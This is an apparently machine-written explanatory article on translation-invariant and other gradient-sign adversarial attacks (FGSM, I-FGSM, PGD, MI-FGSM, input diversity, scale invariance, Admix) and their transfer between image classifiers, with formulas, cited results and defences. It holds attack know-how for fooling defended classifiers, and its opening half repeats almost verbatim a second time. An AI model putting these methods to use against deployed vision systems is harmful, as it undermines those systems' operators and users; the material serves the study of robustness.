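# Translation-invariant gradient attacks (TI-FGSM) and their transfer between image classifiers

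## Adversarial examples, transfer and the fast gradient sign attacks

The translation-invariant fast gradient sign method (TI-FGSM) is an algorithm for making adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* to fool defended models whose inner workings the attacker cannot see. It differs from an older family of attacks only in blurring a gradient before using it.

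An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each of a fixed set of labels. A loss function J(x, y) measures how badly the scores for an image x fit its true label y. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower this loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it. One backward pass through the network computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows whether to increase or decrease each pixel's value to raise the loss, and how steeply the loss responds.

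In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that GoogLeNet, a strong network at the time, gave a photograph by shifting each pixel value by about the smallest amount an 8-bit image can store. Random noise has no comparable effect, even when it is much larger.

### Access, success and size

In the white-box setting, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute its gradients. In the black-box setting, the attacker does not have the model. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) divides the black-box setting by whether the attacker can send the model inputs and see its outputs. Transfer attacks belong to the harder case, in which the attacker cannot. The attacker computes gradients on a surrogate model, uses them to build an adversarial example, and then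 tries the example on the target model. The example transfers if it succeeds on the target.

Transfer is surprising because the two models may have different architectures and training data. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that if networks behave roughly like linear functions, a perturbation only needs to point broadly along the gradient to cause an error, and networks that learn the same task end up with similar gradients. Their test partly supported this. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified the deep network's adversarial examples, they agreed on the wrong label 84.6% of the time. A much less linear model agreed with the deep network in 54.3% of such cases.

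An untargeted attack succeeds if the target model gives any wrong label, a targeted attack only if it gives the label that the attacker chose. Targeted transfer is much harder, and the attacks below appear in their untargeted form. The success rate is the share of adversarial examples that a model misclassifies:

$$\text{success rate} = 100 \times \frac{\text{adversarial examples that the model misclassifies}}{\text{adversarial examples tried}}$$

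Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) use the same measure in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. The measure does not specify which images to count in the denominator, and that choice has mattered.

The attacker also works within a perturbation budget, epsilon. Most of this literature measures the perturbation's size by the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The main alternative is the L2 norm, or Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, which has 268,203 values, changing one value by 16 makes both norms 16, while changing every value by 16 leaves the L-infinity norm at 16 but raises the L2 norm to about 8,286. An L-infinity budget therefore lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to epsilon, and the fast gradient sign attacks exploit this.

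The usual budget is 16 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, or 16/255 in papers that rescale pixels to between 0 and 1. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, justified this limit on the grounds that people perceive changes up to that size as slight noise, if at all. Minimal-perturbation attacks such as DeepFool have no fixed budget and look for the smallest change that alters the label.

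### One step: FGSM

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues treats the loss as a linear function around the clean image. Write g for the gradient and η for the perturbation. The loss then rises by roughly the sum of the products g_i η_i over all pixels i. Each η_i may lie anywhere between −ε and +ε, and no pixel's choice restricts another's, so the best choice is to move every pixel by the full ε in the direction of its own gradient:

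$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

The sign function reduces each pixel's gradient to +1 or −1, so a pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a huge gradient. This is optimal under an L-infinity budget, as long as the linear approximation holds. It would be inefficient under an L2 budget, so the corresponding attack adds the gradient itself, scaled to the permitted length. Because the sign function ignores magnitude, editing the gradient before taking the sign changes the resulting image only at pixels where the edit flips a sign.

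For a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the perturbation shifts the output by εmn. This shift grows with the number of inputs while the L-infinity norm stays at ε, so small changes to an image's many inputs can add up to a large change in the output.

FGSM needs only one gradient computation, but it is a crude attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports that it caused error rates of 63% to 69% on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, for every perturbation budget from 2 to 32. Increasing the budget sixteenfold therefore made little difference. At larger budgets, a linear approximation based on the gradient at the clean image predicts the loss poorly.

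### Several steps: I-FGSM and PGD

One remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. Kurakin and colleagues introduced this as the basic iterative method (BIM) in "Adversarial Examples in the Physical World", and later researchers mostly call it I-FGSM.

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\}$$

Here α is the step size. The clipping keeps each pixel within ε of its original value and within the valid image range of 0 to 255. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by 1 per step and took 20 steps for ε = 16. The standard setting is now 10 steps of 1.6, which add up to exactly 16, so only the 0 to 255 limit can require clipping.

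With this setting, a pixel moves the full 16 only if its gradient has the same sign at all ten steps. If seven steps go up and three go down, the pixel finishes 6.4 from where it started. FGSM moves every pixel by 16, except where clipping to the valid pixel range shortens the move. Two attacks with the same nominal budget can therefore produce perturbations with quite different L2 norms.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, is I-FGSM from a random starting point inside the ε limit:

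$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\big)$$

The projection Π returns the image to the nearest permitted point, which under L-infinity means the same clipping as before. The random start lets the attacker repeat the search from many places. Mądry and colleagues did so up to 100,000 times for individual images from two small data sets, one of handwritten digits and one of tiny photographs. The searches ended at many different perturbations with very similar losses, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. PGD is therefore a good test of a model under white-box attack, but this doesn't imply that its images transfer to other models.

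### Momentum: MI-FGSM

I-FGSM forgets each gradient as soon as it has used it. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a running total, borrowing the momentum term that optimisers use in training networks:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_t, y) \rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

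The total g starts at zero. At each step the attack divides the new gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, because raw gradients differ considerably in scale between steps and a single large one could otherwise dominate the total. The decay factor μ sets how much of the previous total is kept. With μ = 0 the method is I-FGSM. With the standard μ = 1.0, g is the sum of all the normalised gradients so far.

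Suppose an image has two pixels and the first normalised gradient is (0.5, −0.5). Both I-FGSM and MI-FGSM raise the first pixel by 1.6 and lower the second by 1.6, so they compute the same next gradient. Let that be (−0.2, −0.8). I-FGSM uses only the signs of this gradient and lowers both pixels, which returns the first to its original value. MI-FGSM with a decay factor of 1 adds the two gradients and gets (0.3, −1.3). The total for the first pixel is still positive because its first gradient was larger than the opposing second one, so the pixel rises again, to 3.2 above its starting value. The second pixel falls to 3.2 below its starting value in both attacks. With a decay factor below 0.4, the total for the first pixel would be negative and MI-FGSM would lower it too.

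Dong and colleagues varied μ from 0 to 2 and found that success on unseen models peaked at around 1.0. They also measured the angle between successive perturbations and confirmed that the direction changes less in MI-FGSM than in I-FGSM. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, 48.8% of MI-FGSM's images fooled Inception v4, compared with 22.8% of I-FGSM's. Both networks belong to a family of Google image classifiers used throughout this literature.

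### Why more steps can mean less transfer

Iterating made the attack stronger on the surrogate but weaker on the target. I-FGSM fooled the surrogate with all of the images, while one-step FGSM did so with 72.3% of them. On the target, I-FGSM's success rate was 22.8%, compared with 28.2% for FGSM on the same pair of models.

Kurakin and colleagues had reported this pattern in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They built adversarial images on one Inception v3 network and tested them on a second that differed only in its random starting weights and the order of its training examples. They measured the outcome in two ways, shown here as percentages at a budget of 16. The last row is for a variant that steers the image towards the label to which the surrogate assigns the lowest probability.

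| Attack | Error on the surrogate | Error on the target, only images that fooled the surrogate | Error on the target, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65 | 56 | 52 |
| I-FGSM | 78 | 46 | 51 |
| Iterative, least likely label | 100 | 13 | 32 |

FGSM's ten-point lead over I-FGSM in the middle column shrinks to one point in the last, which is well within sampling error for 1,000 images. The middle column probably overstates how well FGSM transfers, because FGSM fools the surrogate on fewer images and is therefore tested on the easier ones. The last column includes images that the target would have mislabelled anyway, and a standard Inception v3 gets about 22% of unaltered ImageNet pictures wrong. These early figures show a large penalty for the least-likely-label attack and a modest one for I-FGSM, whose size depends on how transfer is counted.

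Dong and colleagues' later experiments are cleaner because they used only images that every model originally classified correctly. FGSM beat I-FGSM for most pairs of surrogate and target, but I-FGSM had the higher success rate from Inception v4 to Inception v3, at 35.8% against 32.7%. Wang and colleagues found the same general ordering in 2026 with a different surrogate and newer targets.

The usual explanation is overfitting. Kurakin and colleagues suggested it in one sentence, as a possibility they had not studied, and Dong and colleagues developed it. They argue that FGSM underfits the surrogate because its linear approximation becomes inaccurate at large distances, while I-FGSM follows the surrogate's loss so closely that it climbs small local peaks that other models do not share. Momentum carries the attack past such peaks. Dong and colleagues compare making an adversarial example to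 training a model, where the surrogate corresponds to the training data and transfer corresponds to performance on new data.

Two of their results fit this analogy well. As they raised the number of steps from 1 to 10, I-FGSM's success on unseen models gradually fell, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. When they replaced the single surrogate with several, which in the analogy corresponds to more training data, I-FGSM no longer transferred worse than FGSM. I-FGSM images built jointly on three other networks fooled a held-out Inception v3 72.1% of the time, compared with 45.7% for FGSM. I found no case in their L-infinity ensemble results where FGSM did better.

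## Adversarial examples, transfer and the fast gradient sign attacks

The translation-invariant fast gradient sign method (TI-FGSM) is an algorithm for making adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered very slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* to fool defended models whose inner workings the attacker cannot see. Its only change to an older family of attacks is to blur the gradient before using it.

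An image classifier takes an image's pixel values and returns a score for each of a fixed set of labels. During training, a loss function J(x, y) measures how badly the scores for an image x fit its true label y, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to increase the loss. One backward pass through the network computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives the direction to change each pixel and how steeply the loss responds.

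In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label GoogLeNet gave to a photograph by shifting each pixel value by about the smallest amount an 8-bit image can store. Random noise changes labels far less often, even when it is much larger.

### Access, success and size

Attacks differ in what the attacker knows about the model. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute its gradients. In the black-box setting, the attacker lacks this access. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) divide the black-box setting by whether the attacker can query the model, which means sending it inputs and seeing its outputs. Transfer attacks belong to the harder case, without queries. The attacker uses the gradients of a surrogate model to build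 an adversarial example, then tries it on the target model. The example transfers if it succeeds on the target.

Transfer is surprising because the two models may have different architectures and training data. Goodfellow and colleagues explained it by linearity. If networks behave roughly like linear functions, a perturbation only needs to point broadly along the gradient to cause errors, and networks that learn the same task end up with similar gradients. Their test supported this in part. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified adversarial examples made for the deep network, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. A much less linear model agreed with the deep network in 54.3% of the cases where both erred.

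An untargeted attack succeeds if the target model gives any wrong label, a targeted attack only if it gives the label that the attacker chose. Targeted transfer is much harder, and the attacks below appear in their untargeted form. The success rate is the share of adversarial examples that a model misclassifies:

$$\text{success rate} = 100 \times \frac{\text{adversarial examples that the model misclassifies}}{\text{adversarial examples tried}}$$

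*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses the same measure. The measure doesn't specify which images to count in the denominator, and that choice has mattered.

The attacker must also keep the perturbation within a budget, epsilon (ε). Most papers in this literature measure its size by the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The main alternative is the L2 norm, or Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values. Changing one of them by 16 gives a norm of 16 under both measures. Changing all of them by 16 raises the L2 norm to about 8,286 but leaves the L-infinity norm at 16. An L-infinity budget therefore lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to ε, which the fast gradient sign attacks exploit.

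The usual budget is 16 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, or 16/255 when pixels are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) justifies this limit on the practical ground that people perceive changes up to that size as slight noise, if they notice them at all. Minimal-perturbation attacks such as DeepFool have no fixed budget and search for the smallest change that alters the label.

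### One step: FGSM

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues treats the loss as a linear function around the clean image. Write g for the gradient and η for the perturbation. The loss then rises by roughly the sum of the products of g and η over all pixels. Each pixel's change may lie anywhere between −ε and +ε, and no pixel's choice restricts another's, so the best choice is to move every pixel by the full ε in the direction of its own gradient:

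$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

The sign function reduces each pixel's gradient to +1 or −1, so a pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a huge gradient. This is optimal under an L-infinity budget, as long as the linear approximation holds. It would be inefficient under an L2 budget, so the corresponding attack adds the gradient itself, scaled to the permitted length. Editing the gradient before taking the sign changes the step only at pixels where the edit flips a sign.

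For a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the perturbation shifts the output by εmn. This shift grows with n while the L-infinity norm stays at ε. Images have many inputs, so a small change to each one is enough to shift the output substantially.

FGSM takes little compute because it needs only one gradient, but increasing its budget soon stops helping much. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found that it caused error rates of 63% to 69% on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, across a sixteenfold range of budgets from 2 to 32. A larger budget adds little because the gradient at the clean image is a poor guide to the loss far from that image.

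### Several steps: I-FGSM and PGD

The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin and colleagues introduced this in "Adversarial examples in the physical world" as the basic iterative method (BIM), which later work often calls I-FGSM.

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\}$$

Here α is the step size. Clipping returns any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to that limit, and keeps all values between 0 and 255 so that the result is still an image. The original experiments moved each pixel by 1 per step and took 20 steps for an ε of 16. The standard setting is now 10 steps of 1.6, which can move a pixel by at most 16 in total, so only the 0 to 255 range can cause clipping.

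With ten steps of 1.6, a pixel moves the full distance of 16 only if its gradient has the same sign at every step. If seven steps go up and three go down, the pixel moves only 6.4. FGSM moves every pixel by 16, except where clipping to the valid pixel range reduces the change. Two attacks with the same per-pixel limit can therefore produce perturbations with quite different L2 norms.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made popular, is I-FGSM from a random starting point inside the ε limit:

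$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\big)$$

The projection Π returns the image to the nearest permitted point, which under L-infinity means the same clipping as before. The random start lets the attacker repeat the search from different points, and Mądry and colleagues repeated it 100,000 times for each of a handful of images. The searches ended at many different perturbations with very similar losses, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find perturbations with much higher losses. This makes PGD a good test of a model under white-box attack, but it does not imply that PGD's images transfer to other models.

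### Momentum: MI-FGSM

I-FGSM discards each gradient as soon as it has used it. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a running total, borrowing the momentum term that optimisers use in training networks:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_t, y) \rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

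The total g starts at zero. At each step the attack divides the new gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, because raw gradients differ in scale between steps and a single large one could dominate the total. The decay factor μ sets how much of the previous total is kept at each step. With μ = 0 the method is I-FGSM, and with the standard μ = 1.0, g is the sum of all the normalised gradients so far.

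If an image has two pixels and the first normalised gradient is (0.5, −0.5), I-FGSM and MI-FGSM both raise the first pixel by 1.6 and lower the second by 1.6. They then compute the same next gradient, say (−0.2, −0.8). I-FGSM uses only the signs of this gradient, so it lowers both pixels by 1.6, which returns the first to its original value. MI-FGSM, with a decay factor of 1, adds the two gradients to get (0.3, −1.3), so it raises the first pixel again, to 3.2 above its starting value. Both attacks lower the second pixel to 3.2 below its starting value. With a decay factor under 0.4, MI-FGSM would also have lowered the first pixel in the second step.

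Dong and colleagues varied μ from 0 to 2 and found that success on unseen models peaked around 1.0. They also confirmed that the direction of successive perturbations changes less with MI-FGSM than with I-FGSM. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, 48.8% of the MI-FGSM images fooled Inception v4, a later network of the same family, compared with 22.8% of the I-FGSM images.

### Why more steps can mean less transfer

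I-FGSM's 22.8% is surprising because one-step FGSM reached 28.2% on the same pair. On the surrogate, I-FGSM was the stronger attack, succeeding with all of the images compared with 72.3% for FGSM.

Kurakin and colleagues had already reported this pattern in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They built images on one Inception v3 network and tried them on a second, which differed only in its random starting weights and the order of its training examples. The table shows the outcome, counted in two ways, as percentages at a budget of 16. The last row is for a variant that pushes the image towards the label with the lowest score on the surrogate.

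| Attack | Error on the surrogate | Error on the target, only images that fooled the surrogate | Error on the target, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65 | 56 | 52 |
| I-FGSM | 78 | 46 | 51 |
| Iterative, least likely label | 100 | 13 | 32 |

FGSM's ten-point lead over I-FGSM in the middle column shrinks to one point in the last, which is well within sampling error for 1,000 images. The middle column probably overstates FGSM's lead, because FGSM fools fewer images on the surrogate, and presumably the easier ones. The last column is also imperfect because it includes images that the target would have mislabelled anyway, and a standard Inception v3 mislabels about 22% of unaltered ImageNet images. In these early figures, the least-likely-label attack transfers much less well than FGSM, and ordinary I-FGSM transfers modestly less well, by an amount that depends on how successes are counted.

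Dong and colleagues' later experiments are cleaner because they used only images that every model classified correctly before the attack. FGSM beat I-FGSM in most pairs of surrogate and target, but from Inception v4 to Inception v3, I-FGSM succeeded 35.8% of the time and FGSM 32.7%. Wang and colleagues found the same general ordering in 2026 with a different surrogate and newer targets.

The usual explanation for I-FGSM's weaker transfer is overfitting to the surrogate. Kurakin and colleagues briefly raised this as a possibility they had not studied. Dong and colleagues developed it, arguing that FGSM underfits the surrogate because its linear approximation becomes inaccurate at large distances, while I-FGSM follows the surrogate's loss so closely that it ends up in small local peaks that other models do not share. In their account, momentum carries the attack past such peaks. They compare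 making an adversarial example to training a model, with the surrogate corresponding to the training data and transfer to performance on new data.

Two of their results fit this analogy well. As they raised the number of steps from 1 to 10, I-FGSM's success on unseen models gradually fell, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. When they replaced the single surrogate with several, which in the analogy means more training data, I-FGSM no longer transferred worse than FGSM. Against a held-out Inception v3, images built jointly on three other networks succeeded 72.1% of the time with I-FGSM and 45.7% with FGSM. I-FGSM also beat FGSM on each of the other six models they held out in turn.

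There are explanations other than overfitting. Dong and colleagues mention that steadier directions make the perturbation larger in L2 norm, which might help transfer by itself, and their main experiments do not separate this effect from reduced overfitting. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example* (2023) offers another explanation, which assumes that gradient directions computed close to the clean image transfer best, because images further out are unlike the surrogate's training data and its gradients there are a poor guide to other models.

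Extra steps do not always hurt transfer. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) combined momentum and the translation-invariant blur with input diversity, the random resizing and padding introduced in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018). With all three, 50 steps beat 10 by an average of 6.9% on undefended models. Extra steps seem to hurt only the plain attack, which roughly fits the overfitting explanation if the additions act as regularisers.

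### The NIPS 2017 competition and the defences

Many studies of transfer attacks, including translation-invariant ones, test on a set of 1,000 images from a competition that Google Brain organised for the NIPS machine learning conference in 2017. Kurakin and colleagues describe how the organisers collected new pictures to fit ImageNet's labels, labelled them with an existing classifier and checked the labels by hand. The organisers released 1,000 images for development and kept 5,000 secret for the final scoring. With 1,000 images, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way.

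The organisers ran 91 untargeted attacks against the competing defences, with perturbation budgets between 4 and 16. The winner, MI-FGSM on an ensemble of eight networks, scored 78.2% on average, compared with 34.6% for an FGSM baseline. Its lowest score against any defence was 13.6%. The average probably overstates transfer to unseen models, because the ensemble included adversarially trained networks of a kind that the winning defence also used.

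Defences against transfer come in two main kinds. Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to the training data. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues used it to raise an Inception v3's accuracy on one-step adversarial images from 29.5% to 73.9% at a budget of 16, yet the iterative least-likely-label attack still cut the same model to 1.5%. Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD images instead, which amounts to choosing the weights θ that minimise the worst loss within the budget:

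$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

Their model for CIFAR-10, a data set of very small photographs, classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 45.8% under 20 steps of white-box PGD with a budget of 8, but only to 86.0% on PGD images from an undefended copy of the network, so plain transfer did almost no harm to this model. Ensemble adversarial training, a further variant, also trains on images from attacks on other networks. Three Inception-type models that Florian Tramèr and colleagues trained this way became standard targets.

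Input-processing defences clean or transform the image before it reaches the classifier, for example by JPEG compression or random changes. The winning defence in the 2017 competition was a neural network that removes the perturbation, and *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) describes its training on 14 kinds of attack. The defence's accuracy averaged 95.3% over all the attacks in the competition but was 11.8% against the worst of them. Such cleaning is appealing because perturbations look to people like fine-grained noise, but Kurakin and colleagues point out that they often have a substantial coarse component, which blurring does not remove.

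With momentum alone, attacks transferred poorly to defended models. MI-FGSM images made on a single Inception v3 surrogate fooled the three ensemble-trained networks between 7.8% and 15.2% of the time, compared with nearly half the time for the undefended Inception v4.

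## Theories of why transformed inputs should improve transfer

Momentum steadies an attack by combining gradients from successive steps. Another family of attacks combines gradients from altered copies of the image. At each step the attacker shifts, resizes, dims or otherwise changes the current image, computes the surrogate's gradient on the changed copies, and adjusts the perturbation to raise the loss on all of them. If a perturbation works only because of how the surrogate reacts to one exact arrangement of pixels, it will fail on most of the copies, so the attack should favour perturbations that depend less on such accidents. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, write the shared objective as an expected loss:

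$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\, J(T(x + \delta), y) \,\big]$$

Here δ is the perturbation, T is a randomly chosen transformation, and the expectation is the average over the transformations the attacker allows. In translation-invariant attacks, T shifts the image by a few pixels. To save computation, these attacks blur a single gradient instead of computing one for each shifted copy.

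The objective was originally a solution to a different problem. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, wanted images and objects that would keep fooling a classifier when the camera moved or the light changed. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), maximises the average log-probability of a chosen wrong label $y_t$, minus a penalty for visible change:

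$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x')) - \lambda \, d(t(x'), t(x))\big]$$

Nobody can compute this average exactly, so the method draws new transformations at every gradient step and differentiates through them. Athalye and colleagues attacked Inception v3 on 1,000 images, then randomly rotated, rescaled, shifted and brightened the results and added noise to them. The network gave the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time on average. It also labelled a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

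In both tests, the target was the same network that supplied the gradients. The results show that optimising over transformations makes an adversarial example robust to those transformations, but a separate argument is needed to show that it also makes the example robust to a change of model.

### Input diversity, scale invariance and Admix

Input diversity requires the least computation of the main algorithms. At each step, with probability p, the attack in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* enlarges the image to a random size between 299 and 329 pixels on a side and places it at random on a 330-pixel square of zeros. Otherwise it leaves the image unchanged. The standard p is 0.5. The random placement also shifts the image slightly. Raising p to 1 improves transfer but lowers success on the surrogate, because the attack then never uses the unaltered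 image.

The attack still computes only one gradient per step, so it takes about as much computation as I-FGSM. The paper describes this as a difference from EOT, which averages over transformations. In practice the two differ in degree, since EOT also samples a limited number of transformations at each step, and momentum accumulates the gradients from successive random draws.

Scale invariance uses a fixed set of copies. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, divide all pixel values by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and average the five gradients:

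$$\bar g = \frac{1}{5} \sum_{i=0}^{4} \nabla_x J(x/2^i, y)$$

A ten-step attack therefore needs 50 gradients. Lin and colleagues combined this with a form of momentum that looks ahead before computing each gradient, and called the result SI-NI-FGSM. They chose the scaling after finding that the average loss of four networks on 1,000 images hardly changed when they multiplied the pixel values by anything from 0.1 to 1.3. The fifth copy is scaled by 1/16, or about 0.06, which is just below the range they tested. They do not know why the networks tolerate scaling, but suggest that batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network, may be a reason.

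Admix adds a faint trace of other pictures. At each step Wang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Admix*, draw three images x′ from other categories, add a fifth of each to the current image, and apply the same five scalings:

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{15} \sum_{x'} \sum_{i=0}^{4} \nabla_x J\big((x + 0.2\,x')/2^i,\; y\big)$$

This takes 15 gradients per step. Setting the 0.2 to 0 reduces the method to scale invariance. The idea came from mixup, a training technique that blends two images and their labels. Mixup itself worked poorly as an attack. It lowered success on the surrogate from 100% to 71.8% and barely raised success on Inception v4, from 43.6% to 44.2%. Admix therefore keeps the original image dominant and its label unchanged.

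*The Ultimate Combo* (Yun, Weingarten and colleagues, 2024) timed combinations of these methods on one graphics card. A combination with five copies per step took 0.72 seconds per image, and one with 15 copies took 1.68 seconds. These times rarely matter much, because an attacker can prepare images in advance.

Later methods mostly look for more varied transformations. *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes several of them. Block shuffling and rotation (BSR) rearranges and rotates blocks of the image to vary which parts the surrogate attends to. OPS places different preprocessing operations in front of the surrogate, so that one network acts as many composite networks. The paper's own method stretches and shrinks local blocks, then distorts the perspective of the whole image.

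### The analogy with data augmentation

Dong and colleagues compared crafting an adversarial example to training a network, with the surrogate corresponding to the training data. Lin and colleagues built on this comparison. Engineers with too little training data often add altered copies of what they have, and an attacker with too few surrogates can do something similar.

Lin and colleagues call a transformation T loss-preserving if J(T(x), y) ≈ J(x, y) for every image x. The attacker can then treat f(T(x)) as a new model derived from the surrogate f. They call this method model augmentation. Attacking several derived models at once should help for the same reason that attacking several real ones does.

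The definition covers only the loss, but a useful transformation has to change the gradient while keeping the loss roughly constant. If a transformation preserved the loss exactly at every image, J(T(x), y) and J(x, y) would be the same function of x and would have the same gradient, so averaging over copies would change nothing.

The condition on the loss seems to matter. Yun and colleagues studied 46 augmentations from the training literature and found that adding more of them to an attack usually maintained or improved transfer. However, adding CutMix, which pastes part of another picture over the image, reduced the average success rate of an existing combination from 81.8% to 54.0%. How the augmentations were combined mattered even more. When each augmentation produced its own copies, the surrogate classified 82.4% of the altered clean images correctly and the attack transferred 88.9%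 of the time. Applying the same augmentations one after another to each copy lowered these figures to 21.0% and 26.1%. A surrogate that no longer recognises the picture probably gives gradients that are of little use against other models.

A larger weakness of the analogy is that the derived models all share the surrogate's learned parameters, as Liu and colleagues point out. Standard arguments about generalisation require training and test examples to come from the same distribution, but f(T(x)) for various T is a very unrepresentative sample of the networks that an attacker might face. The analogy also doesn't predict the result in *The Scissors Effect* (2026) that input diversity can reduce transfer when the surrogate is robust to attack, with resizing causing most of the reduction.

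If augmentation is the right explanation, blurring a gradient should help only as far as it reproduces the average gradient over shifted copies of the image, and only if networks treat those copies alike. Lin and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues in the Admix experiments, tested translation-invariant attacks as baselines and in combination with other methods. In the Admix comparison, the translation-invariant attack was the weakest of four input transformations against undefended models, but it usually beat input diversity against adversarially trained ones. The augmentation analogy doesn't explain why the type of target should matter in this way.

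### Averaging away gradient noise

Perhaps the averaging matters more than the transformations. Suppose the surrogate's gradient at each pixel is the sum of a signal that other models share and random noise with variance σ². Averaging over m independent draws leaves the signal intact and reduces the noise variance to σ²/m. Fast gradient sign attacks use only the gradient's sign at each pixel, so the noise matters only when it reverses that sign.

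For example, let the signal be 1 and the noise be normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. A single gradient then has the right sign about 69% of the time, and the average of 15 independent gradients about 97% of the time. But the copies all pass through one network, and their errors are unlikely to be independent. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

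$$\sigma^2 \left( \rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m} \right)$$

With ρ = 0.5, 15 copies give the right sign only about 75% of the time, and no number of copies can raise this above 76%. Averaging removes errors that vary between copies, but not errors that the surrogate makes on every copy. Results from Yun and colleagues are consistent with this. Their largest combination used 165 copies per step, and a random 30 of these gave roughly the same transfer in about a seventh of the time. Adding copies to older attacks also hardly improved transfer.

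Variance tuning applies the idea without resizing or shifting the image. In the formula in Wang and colleagues' 2026 review, the attack subtracts the current gradient from the average gradient over a neighbourhood of the image, then adds the difference to the current gradient. If both terms come from the same step, the current gradient cancels and leaves the neighbourhood average.

Yun and colleagues also proved a result about added noise. Let ξ be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and let L be an upper limit on the length of the loss gradient. The averaged gradient

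$$\hat g(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\nabla_x J(x + \xi, y)\big]$$

can then change by at most L√(2/π)/σ per unit of distance between images. Their theorem has σ² in the denominator, but the integral in the proof evaluates to σ. Either way, wider noise gives a lower limit and a gradient that changes more slowly from one attack step to the next. They expect such a gradient to reflect fewer peculiarities of the surrogate.

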